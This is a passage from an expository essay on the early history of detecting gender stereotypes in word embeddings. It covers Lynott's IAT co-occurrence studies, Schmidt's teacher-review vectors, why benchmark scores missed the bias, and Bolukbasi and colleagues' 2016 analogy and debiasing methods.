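Words for traits, such as "gentle" and "gossipy", are about as close to "he" as to "she", and Lenton and colleagues found no significant gender stereotyping of traits. They suggest that trait words tend to have more meanings, which would blur their vectors. Another possibility, which they had predicted from a theory in social psychology, is that people infer stereotypes about traits from the roles they see men and women in. For example, people see women working as nurses and conclude that women are caring.

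Their result still counts as a measurement of gender stereotypes in word vectors, with human judgements to compare against, four years before word2vec.

### Word counts and the IAT

In *Modelling the IAT*, Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012) investigated what the IAT measures, without using vectors. The test's supporters held that it reveals deep, unconscious attitudes. Lynott and his co-authors suspected that people who have to answer very quickly rely on which words they have often met together. Someone with no strong view about fat people might still link "fat" with "stupid" because the two words often appear in the same sentences. If so, the size of the bias in an IAT should be predictable from text.

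They collected 16 published or forthcoming IATs with 1,825 participants in all. Three concerned gender, two race and three obesity, and the rest covered such subjects as alcohol, doping in sport, and flowers and insects. For the text they used Web 1T, a table of phrase counts that Google compiled in 2006 from more than a trillion words of web pages. They counted how often each category word occurred near each attribute word, in either order and with at most three words in between. For the flower and insect test, the bias in the text is a ratio:

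[n(flower, pleasant) + n(insect, unpleasant)] / [n(flower, unpleasant) + n(insect, pleasant)]

Here n is the number of times the words occur together. A ratio above 1 means the text favours the pairing that people find easier.

The ratios ranged from 0.2 to 7.3 and accounted for 61% of the variation in the size of the human biases (r² = 0.612). With the logarithms of the counts, the figure was 60%. Lynott and several of the same researchers added in 2019 that Black names in this work had been much more likely than white names to occur with negative words.

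The fit is striking for such crude arithmetic, but it rests on only 16 data points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 61% is about 22% to 85%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the tests as independent when the three obesity tests came from one article, as did the three gender tests.

Raw counts also depend on how common each word is, not only on how strongly the words are associated. Suppose that "flower" is three times as common as "insect", that pleasant words are twice as common as unpleasant ones, and that the words mix entirely at random. For every time "insect" appears with an unpleasant word, it appears with a pleasant one twice, while "flower" appears with unpleasant words three times and pleasant words six times. The ratio is (6 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 1.4, a bias in favour of flowers that comes from word frequency alone. PMI would correct for this.

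A larger comparison did not settle how much popularity contributed. In *Modelling Implicit Attitudes with Large Corpora*, Lynott, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) gathered dozens of IATs with more than 10,000 participants and tried several ways of turning counts into predictions. Raw frequencies again correlated significantly with the human biases. Models using log likelihood, which accounts for the frequency of both words, did much worse, as expected if popularity had produced part of the fit. But conditional probabilities, which account for the frequency of only one of the two words, also did well.

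A correlation between language and attitudes does not show that text shapes attitudes. Lynott and colleagues listed three possibilities in 2012: language produces the biases, the biases produce the language, or each influences the other. *Are You What You Read?* (Lynott, Walsh and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the first. The researchers built an IAT about immigration from words that appeared in more hostile contexts on the *Daily Mail* website than on the *Guardian* website, and gave it to readers of the two British newspapers.

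After exclusions, the average bias score was 0.91 for 76 *Mail* readers and 0.79 for 84 *Guardian* readers. The difference was in the expected direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Among people who read their paper at least once a week, the gap was wider, with averages of 0.91 and 0.75 (p = 0.013). People also choose newspapers that suit their opinions, so the gap could exist even if reading the papers had no effect on bias.

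The 2012 result is in some tension with the first draft of the psychological study. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write there that embeddings greatly amplify the signal in simple co-occurrence, and that raw co-occurrence probabilities gave substantially weaker results in pilot work. They cite Macfarlane (2013), *Extracting semantics from the Enron corpus*, a technical report from Bryson's department at Bath.

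Macfarlane built a semantic space from the emails of the American energy company Enron, as an alternative to the IAT for studying attitudes. The best version combined features of latent semantic analysis and another count-based method. It reached 86.86% accuracy on a test of free association, in which people name the first word that comes to mind. In the space, words for competence were associated with youth and words for incompetence with old age. Career words were associated with male words, and family words with female words. Enron's name was also closer to pleasant words than the name of its competitor Dynegy was. Macfarlane took these results as support for the method but wanted further studies that would replicate IAT experiments exactly.

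The weaker results with raw counts may not conflict with Lynott's findings, because the tasks are so different. As Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors point out, those results concerned free association, which requires getting individual pairs of words right. Lynott's group needed only the overall size of each bias, and they added up the counts for as many as 25 attribute words, so errors in single pairs could cancel out. They also had a trillion words to count. In one company's emails, many sensible pairs of words will never occur together, and a vector can still draw on second-order association when a count of zero is useless.

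A much larger comparison supports the view that direct counts work, but less reliably. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tested how well 675 variants of language models could predict reaction times on the gender and career IAT. They used the average time for each pair of words, taken from 802,070 people in Britain and the United States. The best model based on direct counts correlated with the reaction times at 0.49, and the best word2vec model at 0.60.

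Porshnev and colleagues also ran a stricter test by splitting the participants into two halves. Only 8 of the 60 direct-count variants (13%) clearly improved the prediction in both halves, beyond what word length, word frequency and country could explain. Of the 360 word2vec variants, 106 (29%) did so. A set of ready-made vectors from GloVe, another type of embedding, failed the test with all three distance measures tried.

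### A gender direction in teacher reviews

Schmidt came to the subject from the digital humanities, where scholars use computers to study texts. In the October 2015 blog post, Schmidt asked what the network of meanings in a language would look like without its gendered patterns. To find out, Schmidt trained word2vec on the 14 million reviews from RateMyProfessors, a website where American and Canadian students rate their teachers. The model was a skip-gram with 500 numbers per word and a window of about 12 words. Schmidt removed most proper names so that teachers' first names would not dominate the results.

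The words furthest along the gender direction were recognisably student gossip. "Jerk" was among the most male words, while "ditzy", "flighty", "spunky" and "goddess" were strongly female.

The next step was to take gender out. Vector rejection removes from one vector everything that points along another. For a word vector w and the gender direction g, the new vector is

w′ = w − [(w · g) / (g · g)] g

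The fraction measures how much of g the word's vector contains. The formula subtracts that much, which leaves a vector at right angles to g. In the toy embedding with columns for male, female and royal, "man" is (1, 0, 0) and "woman" is (0, 1, 0), so woman − man gives g = (−1, 1, 0). For "queen", which is (0, 1, 1), the fraction is 1/2 and the new vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1). For "king", which is (1, 0, 1), the fraction is −1/2 and the new vector is also (0.5, 0.5, 1), so both words still mean that somebody is royal but no longer indicate gender.

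Schmidt had first used rejection on words with several meanings. In vectors from old newspapers, rejecting "cashier", "depositors" and "check" from "bank" left a vector whose nearest neighbour, apart from "bank" itself, was "river". To remove gender, Schmidt rejected he − she from every word in the teacher reviews, and then man − woman. (Two rejections in a row do not quite clear both directions. Unless the two are at right angles, the second puts back a little of the first.)

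Removing he − she gives "he" and "she" identical vectors, so "he" necessarily became the nearest word to "she". Other changes depended on the reviews. "Guy" rose from 1,826th place among the neighbours of "she" to about sixth, "bubbly" and "ditzy" dropped out of the top twenty, and "professor" replaced "teacher". Schmidt attributed the last change to students being more likely to use the grander title for men, either because more women hold junior posts or because students show them less respect. The nearest word to "bossy" had been "pushy", but with gender removed, "arrogant" and "cocky" came fairly close.

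The most interesting result was a list of what Schmidt called gendered synonyms, pairs of words that mean much the same except that students use one for men and the other for women. Schmidt took all the words that leaned male and all those that leaned female, removed gender from both groups, and compared every word in one group with every word in the other. The list contained the 377 pairs in which each word was the other's closest match, ranked by how much of the original difference between the two words gender could explain.

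The top pairs are, as one would hope, "he" and "she", "man" and "woman", and "uncle" and "aunt". Further down, the list pairs words that are not counterparts by definition. "Genius" and "goddess" rank 18th, "surgeon" and "nurse" 32nd, and "philosophy" and "sociology" 71st. "King" and "queen", the standard example in the analogy literature, rank only 59th. Schmidt observes that an academic gains more from a review that says "genius" than from one that says "goddess".

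Three of the first 100 pairs are reversed. "Wife", "girlfriend" and "girlfriends" are on the male side, and "husband", "boyfriend" and "boyfriends" are on the female side, presumably because students mention wives and girlfriends mostly when they write about men, and husbands and boyfriends mostly when they write about women. The direction reflects how students use words, regardless of what the words mean.

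Schmidt also looked for female-leaning words without a good male counterpart. Several, including "unbalanced" and "invasive", had "inappropriate" as their nearest match, but gender explained little of the difference. Schmidt took this to mean that students have more words for calling women unprofessional than they have for men.

The post's evidence is exploratory. It includes no significance tests and no comparison with what people say they believe. Schmidt was unsure whether his formula for ranking the pairs was right and invited readers to correct it. Some pairs look like noise, such as "stroke" and "breast" or "heap" and "piles". Still, the list clearly shows that word2vec had learned stereotypes along with grammar.

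Schmidt's stated aim in the post was to understand language rather than change it. He removed gender from the vectors to see where it had been, and mentioned a "genderless autocorrect" and a bias detector only in passing. The following summer, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same basic operation in hard debiasing to make vectors that other programs could use.

### The claims to be first

In June 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that they were initiating the study of stereotypes in word embeddings. Schmidt had published a list of stereotyped pairs and a way of removing gender about eight months earlier. Lenton and her co-authors had measured gender stereotypes in 2009 using vectors from latent semantic analysis, which seem to count as embeddings because they fit the usual definition. The June claim is right only if it is limited to formal papers on the new kind of vector.

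The psychological study made a larger claim. In August 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that they were showing "for the first time" that standard machine learning, applied to ordinary language, produces human-like biases. The 2009 study is also a counterexample to this claim, assuming latent semantic analysis counts as standard machine learning. Another is Macfarlane's report from November 2013, which they cite for a different finding. It reported an association of men with careers and women with families, which the 2016 preprint also presents. Lynott's group had also already compared text with 16 IATs.

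Lynott asked whether a larger bias in the text goes with a larger bias in people, which was in one respect a harder question than the one Caliskan and her co-authors addressed. They showed that the biases exist in both text and people but, as Porshnev and colleagues point out, did not link the two sets of measurements directly.

The 2016 preprint was probably the first study to take the vectors that programmers were already downloading, run the published word lists from a series of psychological tests on them, and find the expected association every time. None of the earlier studies had done all of this. In a later version, Caliskan and colleagues open their findings with nearly the same sentence as in the preprint, but leave out the words "for the first time".

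## Why embedding researchers did not notice

Checking word vectors for a stereotype takes a few lines of code, but the pre-2016 papers on word2vec and GloVe seem to contain no such check.

The best-documented explanation is that researchers judged embeddings by tests in which stereotypes barely affected the score. Researchers may also have admired the gender direction too much to question it, not known about the psychological studies, thought text could not hurt anybody, or seen the stereotypes and found them too obvious to mention. These other explanations are harder to test because much of the evidence is what people did not write.

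### The Google analogy set

Google distributed a set of 19,544 analogy questions with the word2vec code, and it became the standard test. According to *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov and his co-authors compiled a list of word pairs by hand for each of 14 relationships, nine of them grammatical, and then joined pairs from the same list into questions. A list of 68 large American cities and their states, for example, produced about 2,500 questions.

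One of the relationships is between male and female words, such as brother and sister, groom and bride, or stepson and stepdaughter. It accounts for 506 questions, usually under the name "family". Kenneth Church, a language researcher at IBM, tried the whole set on the Google News vectors. These are some of the results from Church (2016), *Word2Vec*:

| Relationship | Example | Questions | Share of the set | Answered correctly |
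|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | young, younger | 1,332 | 6.8% | 91% |
| Family | uncle, aunt | 506 | 2.6% | 85% |
| World capitals | Zagreb, Croatia | 4,695 | 24.0% | 79% |
| Cities and states | Worcester, Massachusetts | 2,467 | 12.6% | 71% |
| Currencies | Vietnam, dong | 866 | 4.4% | 35% |

The program is most likely to get a family question right when the vector from "uncle" to "aunt" is nearly the same as the vector from "stepson" to "stepdaughter". Embeddings with a consistent gender direction therefore tend to score higher in this category, and "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he" along that same direction.

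But the score does not measure that lean. None of the 14 relationships concerns occupations or character traits, so the vector for "nurse" can affect the result only if "nurse" is returned as a wrong answer. An embedding could place every occupation far to one side of the gender direction and still get full marks. An embedding that failed every family question would lose only 2.6% of the total.

Mikolov and his co-authors believed that the more accurately word vectors answered these questions, the more useful they should be in certain applications. Even if they were right, vectors that are useful for finding the capital of Croatia can also place "programmer" closer to men than to women.

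### Word-similarity lists

The other common kind of test starts from human judgements. People rate pairs of words for how alike or how related they are, and a researcher then ranks the same pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The usual score is a rank correlation, which measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Researchers often multiply the result by 100. Two standard lists are Rubenstein and Goodenough's from 1965 and WordSim-353, which has 353 pairs.

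Only the order matters, so a small change in a few similarities usually leaves the score where it was. Five invented pairs show this. The last column gives the similarities after somebody has removed the gender direction:

| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, automobile | 9.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| nurse, doctor | 7.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| bread, butter | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
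| nurse, receptionist | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| cup, planet | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The people rank "bread" and "butter" third and "nurse" and "receptionist" fourth, while the vectors reverse those two pairs. The ranks of each pair differ by 1 (d = 1), so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. After the change, the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" is more than a tenth lower, but the order of the pairs is the same, so ρ is still 0.9.

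These lists are a poor way to look for prejudice because the human ratings serve as the correct answers. If the raters judge "nurse" to be closer to "woman" than to "man", an embedding with the same bias scores higher, and correcting the bias would lower its score.

### Scores before and after removing gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran what amounts to a direct test of these benchmarks, although they had another purpose. After taking the gender direction out of most of the Google News vectors in 2016, they wanted to show that the vectors still worked. They compared the originals with the results of hard debiasing and of a milder method, soft debiasing:

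| Benchmark | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein–Goodenough | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WordSim | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

(The scores are lower than those in other publications because the team used only part of the vocabulary.)

The largest change in the benchmark scores is 0.4 points. The team also asked American crowd workers to judge the 150 best analogies that each set of vectors produced for "she" and "he". The workers rated 19% as stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after. A researcher could not have told from the benchmark scores alone which set of vectors still had its gender direction.

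The similarity scores hardly move because gender makes up a small part of most vectors. If w, v and the gender direction g all have length one, the similarity of two words splits into a gender part and everything else:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + the rest

For 327 occupation words, the average absolute value of w · g was 0.08. If two occupations both have a value of that size, with the same sign, gender contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. If their total similarity is 0.40, removing the gender part and scaling the vectors back to length one gives (0.40 − 0.0064)/(1 − 0.0064), or about 0.396. Similarities change more between words with larger gender components, such as "receptionist", but a general list is unlikely to contain many pairs of such words.

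The analogy score, 57.0 both times, is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the test's questions concerns gender. Removing gender could hardly have changed the result. The 8,000 questions cover the forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, such as "good is to better as rough is to ?" They come from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), written at Microsoft Research, and predate Google's set. Google's set would have been a more demanding test, though the loss might still have been small, since hard debiasing deliberately leaves words such as "queen" and "sister" gendered.

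Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) write in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that standard test data have the same weakness in other parts of language processing. Such data often contain more references to men than to women, and so many things affect a program's answers that the effect of gender is hidden among them. Averages can also hide it. In their hypothetical example, a program works out which person a pronoun refers to. For "secretary" it is right 60% of the time when the pronoun is female and 20% when it is male, and for "doctor" the figures are reversed, so its average is 40% for each sex.

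Sun and colleagues also note that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together after hard debiasing. So the 2016 scores show that removing the gender direction had no noticeable effect on benchmark performance, but they don't show what would happen if every trace of the stereotypes were removed.

### What critics and reviewers looked for

Researchers did criticise the benchmarks, sometimes severely. In June 2016, the month of Bolukbasi's workshop paper, *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) examined how much of an analogy score comes from consistent differences between vectors. It compared the standard arithmetic with deliberately crude methods. For a question such as "banana is to bananas as dog is to ?", one method ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of "dog". This got 70% of the plurals right. Another moved from "dog"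 in the wrong direction, away from the plural, and still got 45%.

Across all categories, the standard arithmetic scored an average of 60% and the nearest-neighbour method about 24%. When Linzen allowed words from the question as answers, the program returned one of them 98% of the time. A good part of an analogy score therefore reflects which words lie close together, and the score depends heavily on the rule against repeating words from the question.

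Linzen's paper mentions gender twice, once as the category that fits neither grammar nor knowledge of the world, and once as an example of a category too small to affect the overall accuracy much. The paper is a short note about one technical problem, and there was no reason for it to cover stereotypes. Still, Linzen examined all 14 categories closely in 2016 and took only a technical interest in the one about men and women.

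Church found a different flaw that August. In a fair test with a large vocabulary, the same word should seldom appear in more than one position, but every word in Google's set appears in at least two. The set uses only 905 different words, so a program given those words can search them instead of 300,000. Church exploited such regularities to write a "cheating" solution that got 98.7% right. The Google News vectors got 1% right on 190 analogies adapted from the SAT, a college entrance exam.

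The people who used embeddings paid attention to the same scores. RARE Technologies' *Making sense of word2vec* compares GloVe and word2vec on 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia by analogy accuracy, running time and memory. GloVe reached 67.1% in about four hours with 9,414 megabytes, and word2vec reached 68.3% in under nine hours with 628 megabytes. The ACL Wiki's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* keeps a table of published results with columns for accuracy on meaning, accuracy on grammar and the training text. A successor, the Bigger analogy test set, appeared in 2016 with 99,200 questions and allowed more than one correct answer where needed. None of the four types of relation listed in the ACL Wiki's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* is about stereotypes; two are about how words are formed, and two are about meaning and facts.

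The peer reviewers of the second word2vec paper, by Mikolov and colleagues, did not bring up stereotypes either. The NIPS conference published their three reviews from 2013 and the researchers' reply. One reviewer was puzzled that adding vectors works and hoped for an explanation. Another objected that one comparison was misleading because word2vec had learned from up to 30 times as much text as the models it was compared with.

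The third reviewer came closest to the question of stereotypes, complaining, "I have no idea about the nature and source of the data". A reader who knows where the text comes from can at least guess what prejudices it contains. But the reviewer wanted clarity, a fair comparison and tests on practical tasks. The programmers replied that analogies were "at least a somewhat reasonable metric" of quality and promised to release their code, but they did not describe the data.

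Less is known about how reviewers judged the first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. A CSPaper forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, mentions "strong reject" ratings at the 2013 ICLR conference but quotes none of the reviews. The dblp bibliography lists the paper as a workshop poster at the same conference. Neither source shows what the reviewers thought about the content of the vectors.

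### A successful example

The gender direction itself was hard to overlook. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig say in the abstract of their 2013 paper that their vectors learned the male–female relationship automatically, and one of their figures shows it for three pairs of words. Church calls the king and queen analogy word2vec's "hook", meaning the first success that persuades people to download a program and try it.

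Researchers plainly saw the gender direction and presented it as an achievement. They may have been too impressed by the famous "queen" example to examine other words along that direction, but this is a guess. There is also a good argument that the example should have led to an earlier discovery, since a direction from "he" to "she" is exactly what a person needs to find the stereotypes, and both Schmidt and Bolukbasi's group started from one.

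The form of the test may have mattered more than admiration. A test question needs an agreed answer, such as "queen" for "man is to king as woman is to ?". A person compiling a test set would leave out "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" because it has no agreed answer. The program can answer that question, but only if someone thinks to enter it.

### The results from psychology

Anyone who knew the psychological studies would have had good reason to look for stereotypes in word embeddings. Lenton and her co-authors had measured gender stereotypes in 2009 with vectors from latent semantic analysis. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig compared their new vectors with vectors from latent semantic analysis on grammar questions. The older vectors got at most 16.5% of the questions right and the new ones 39.6%. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig do not cite the psychologists.

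This separation lasted into 2016. The July paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues has 41 references, including works on the IAT, benevolent sexism and how Wikipedia describes women. It does not cite Lenton's study, Lynott's comparison of text with IAT results, or Bryson's 2008 paper. The researchers were looking for background on gender and language, so they probably did not know that somebody had already measured gender stereotypes in word vectors. Caliskan's group, which included Bryson, made the connection to psychology.

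The gap between disciplines explains why nobody applied the earlier result to word2vec. It is a much weaker explanation for why nobody rediscovered the result sooner, since Schmidt's post shows that doing so required no knowledge of psychology.

### Text without people

Perhaps few researchers thought that an embedding could treat a person unfairly. *The social impact of natural language processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) contrasts the field with medicine, which has long had an ethics code for experiments. Language researchers had mostly tried to improve linguistic analysis using anonymous collections of text, typically newswire and novels, which were already public, often old and only loosely tied to a particular author. Because their experiments did not involve living people, researchers did not have to ask whether the work might do harm.

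Hovy and Spruit searched the field's online archive for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results. These were a panel discussion, a book review, and a 2014 paper that dealt mostly with legal matters and the quality of data sets. The ACL, the field's professional association, held its first workshop on ethics in language processing in 2017.

The archive search is good evidence that researchers seldom published about ethics. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because a paper could report that "nurse" lies near "she" without using the word "ethics".

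Other computer scientists were already studying discrimination by algorithms. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of racial discrimination in online advertisements, a 2015 study of gender in image searches for occupations, and definitions of fairness for programs that sort people into categories. They point out that those definitions require a set of individuals, a decision about each one and a sensitive feature such as sex. A file of word vectors contains no individuals and makes no decisions, so the researchers most interested in unfair software had no ready-made method for examining it.

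Papers that used word2vec were also seldom about it. Church describes it as playing a supporting role, which was usually to turn text into numbers for a neural network. A researcher who wanted a better network had little reason to study the vocabulary file that came with word2vec.

Unlike the explanation about benchmarks, this one also fits the end of the delay. The benchmarks were the same in 2016 as in 2013, so if they were the only reason the stereotypes went unnoticed, the stereotypes should have stayed unnoticed. The use of the vectors, however, had changed. At the start of the July paper, Bolukbasi's group names two applications, résumé parsing (from 2015) and web page ranking (from April 2016). An error in either can affect somebody's career. Schmidt's post and the papers from Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's groups all appeared within ten months of one another. This seems more likely to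 reflect a change in what people thought worth asking than a coincidence, though this is an inference from the dates.

### The reception in June 2016

Some people may have seen the associations and found them too ordinary to report. The reactions to Bolukbasi's workshop paper lend this some support. On 24 June 2016, a specialist in language processing welcomed the paper but did not find its result very surprising. The specialist was more troubled by the field's habit of treating statistics about words as facts about the world, despite reporting bias.

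Rudinger (2017) lays out the reasoning behind that habit in lecture slides on bias in text. A program needs knowledge of the world to understand language, and it should learn that knowledge from text because vast quantities of text contain it. Rudinger then presents reporting bias and human prejudice as complications. To someone who reasons this way, a link between "nurse" and "she" can look like knowledge that the program has correctly learned.

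One reader of the June discussion thought that the whole affair seemed dramatic only because people claimed that embeddings capture meaning. The same pattern is visible in plain counts. In Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often phrases occur in books, "she is a nurse" is far more frequent than "he is a nurse", and "she is a programmer" does not appear at all. Nobody would be shocked by that, the reader suggested, because nobody claims that a table of phrase counts holds the meanings of words. (These counts follow the stereotype, while "male nurse" and "female nurse" go against it. Counting phrases can give either answer, depending on the phrase.)

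Others argued that a bias in the data is there for a reason, and that removing it throws away information. Church's column, accepted in August, has a footnote on Bolukbasi's work that finds "plenty of evidence of bias". Church then suggests that somebody could publish an evaluation of how well word2vec detects gender and bias.

All these people were responding to a result that somebody else had just published, and almost any finding seems obvious afterwards. None of the readers who commented in June mentioned having run the check before. A person could also expect the vectors to contain some stereotypes without knowing how strong they were, or guessing that "homemaker" would complete the analogy about computer programmers.

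Even the researchers who discovered the problem gave different accounts of how visible it was. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the embeddings "blatantly sexist". Princeton University's *Biased bots* quotes Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, as saying that such biases "are easy to overlook when designers are creating systems". These descriptions can both be true, because the stereotypes are obvious in a list of the occupations nearest to "she", but a designer who never prints that list won't see them.

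### Counting papers and reading silence

Researchers published little on the subject before 2015. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) found that the field's main archive held 224 papers on detecting gender bias by June 2021, the earliest from 2004. The yearly count began to climb steadily in 2015 and reached 83 in 2019 and 107 in 2020, with another 40 papers in the first months of 2021.

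Those three figures add up to 230, more than the supposed total since 2004, so they cannot all be yearly counts from the same collection. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. The survey covers prejudice in novels, news and conversation as well as in software, and the rise began a year before the papers on embeddings, so the 2016 studies cannot have started the growing interest in gender bias that they joined.

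Stańczak and Augenstein found in their survey that most newly published language models in 2021 still came without any test for gender bias, with GPT-3 as a notable exception. Gender bias was well known in the field by then, but researchers did not have to test for it in order to publish. Something similar may have been true in 2014, when a better analogy score was enough for a paper and a list of stereotypes would not have strengthened it.

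The best-known statement about the delay comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who write of the "hundreds or thousands" of earlier papers on embeddings that "none of these papers have recognized how blatantly sexist the embeddings are". They do not describe a search, and it would be hard to show that none of so many papers had recognized this. Their own June paper did not mention Schmidt's post, which suggests that earlier observations of this kind are easy to miss.

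Embedding papers from before 2016 probably did not mention stereotypes, but that doesn't show that researchers failed to notice them. A paper typically had room for a table of scores and a few sample answers, which the researchers chose. Someone who saw the answer "homemaker" in 2014 could have laughed, winced or thought it a quirk of the news text, and then gone back to capitals and currencies. Old emails, discarded drafts or interviews with the people who ran the programs might show how often that happened.

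## The 2016 analogy study and the objection to its method

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where ordinary words fall along the gender direction, then paid people to judge whether the results matched a stereotype. Schmidt's earlier list of gendered word pairs from teacher reviews had no such check. The study's best-known result, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", is also its weakest evidence, because of a rule in the software that few readers knew about.

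### A thousand pairs in June

The June 2016 workshop paper starts with a list of common professions that excludes words gendered by definition, such as "waitress". (The text gives 215 professions and a caption gives 249.) Several professions were clearly closer to "he" or to "she", and the direction was the same in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had a program search the Google News vectors for pairs of words that differ in the way "he" and "she" differ, and kept the best 1,000. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They called a pair stereotyped in 21% of their judgements and nonsensical in 32%.

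All ten workers saw a stereotype in surgeon/nurse, architect/interior designer, Hummer/minivan, beers/cocktails and professor emeritus/associate professor (male side first). In 505 of the pairs, no worker saw a stereotype. In a random sample of twelve of those, half paired a male first name with a female one, such as Jon/Heidi, and another was sausages/buns.

### Occupations between "she" and "he"

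For the July paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News set and dropped long entries and those with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They then gave each occupation a score along the she − he direction and called that score its projection.

The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

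Ten crowd workers also rated how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female. The projections agreed moderately with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ten people's votes are a rough measure of a stereotype, which lowers the correlation, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the vectors. For example, they place "protege" among the most male occupations, where few people would put it.

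The projections agreed much better with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The two sets differ in both text and training method, so a quirk of either one is unlikely to explain where the occupations fall.

### The principal component of ten pairs

A direction based on two words captures every difference between them, not only gender. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". For their more formal measures, Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs. Three are pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two are family words (mother–father and daughter–son), four are general words for people (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male) and one is a pair of first names (Mary–John).

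They first tested each pair on two lists of words that crowd workers had suggested. One list had words gendered by definition, such as "menswear", and the other had words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Each contained the 50 most common female suggestions and the 50 most common male ones. A pair sorted a word correctly if the word lay nearer to the matching member of the pair. "She" and "he" sorted 92% of the definitional words correctly and 89% of the stereotypical ones, so the pair separated words by stereotype almost as well as by definition. The lowest score on each list was 75%, for Mary–John on the definitional words and female–male on the stereotypical ones.

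("Male" itself lies on the female side of the combined direction, though not as far over as "female". The researchers could only speculate about the reason, and mention phrases such as "male nurse".)

To combine the pairs, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that best fits a set of vectors. With the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀ scaled to length one, the first principal component is the vector g of length one that maximises

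(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

Dividing this sum by ten gives the share of the variation that g accounts for. For example, suppose there are three differences in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The best direction is (1, 0), which gives 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28 out of a possible 3, or 76%. The upward and downward deviations do not reinforce each other, so the second component captures them.

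In the Google News vectors, the first component accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. If the differences had pointed in random directions in the 300-dimensional space, they would have been almost at right angles to one another, and each component would have accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* with a longer list of pairs, and found that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variation and the first five for nearly 80%. Gender pairs share one dominant direction, but about half of the variation in the longer list lies outside it.

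Some of the remainder is specific to one pair. For example, "babysit" is closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" by more than the general difference between female and male words would predict.

### The pair generator

The standard analogy task needs three words and returns a fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a method that would start from "she" and "he" alone, so that nobody had to decide in advance to ask about doctors or programmers. Their program scores every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

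S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The threshold δ limits how far apart x and y may be, and the group set it to 1. For vectors of length one,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The June paper uses the same formula with "he" and "she" in the opposite order.

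Without the threshold, "her" would be the best female partner for almost every word, because the main difference between "her" and a random word is that "her" is more feminine. Ordinary vector arithmetic, which looks for pairs whose difference is as close as possible to she − he in both length and direction, fails in another way. When the researchers tried it, they got "seventh inning" with "eighth inning", "east" with "west" and "tripled" with "doubled". Their own formula gave "volleyball" with "football" and "interior designer" with "architect".

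Ten crowd workers again judged the results, this time the 150 best pairs. A few examples show the range of votes, with the female side first:

| Pair | Votes for "appropriate" | Votes for "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|
| midwife, doctor | 1 | 10 |
| nurse, surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| softball, baseball | 4 | 8 |
| hairdresser, barber | 6 | 5 |
| handbag, briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| queen, king | 10 | 0 |
| kinda, guy | 1 | 0 |

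Bolukbasi and his co-authors report 72 pairs that at least five of the ten workers considered appropriate and 29 that at least five considered stereotyped. The votes in their appendix suggest that the threshold for a stereotype was six, since 29 pairs have six or more stereotype votes and 38 have five or more.

The formula picks the pairs that line up best with gender, so stereotypes are more likely to appear among them than in a random sample. A result of 29 out of 150 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the embedding is stereotyped. The questionnaire also gave workers "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype. This could easily have raised the votes for "midwife" and "doctor" or "nurse" and "surgeon", but it could hardly have raised those for "cupcakes" and "pizzas", which six workers called a stereotype.

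### Direct and indirect bias

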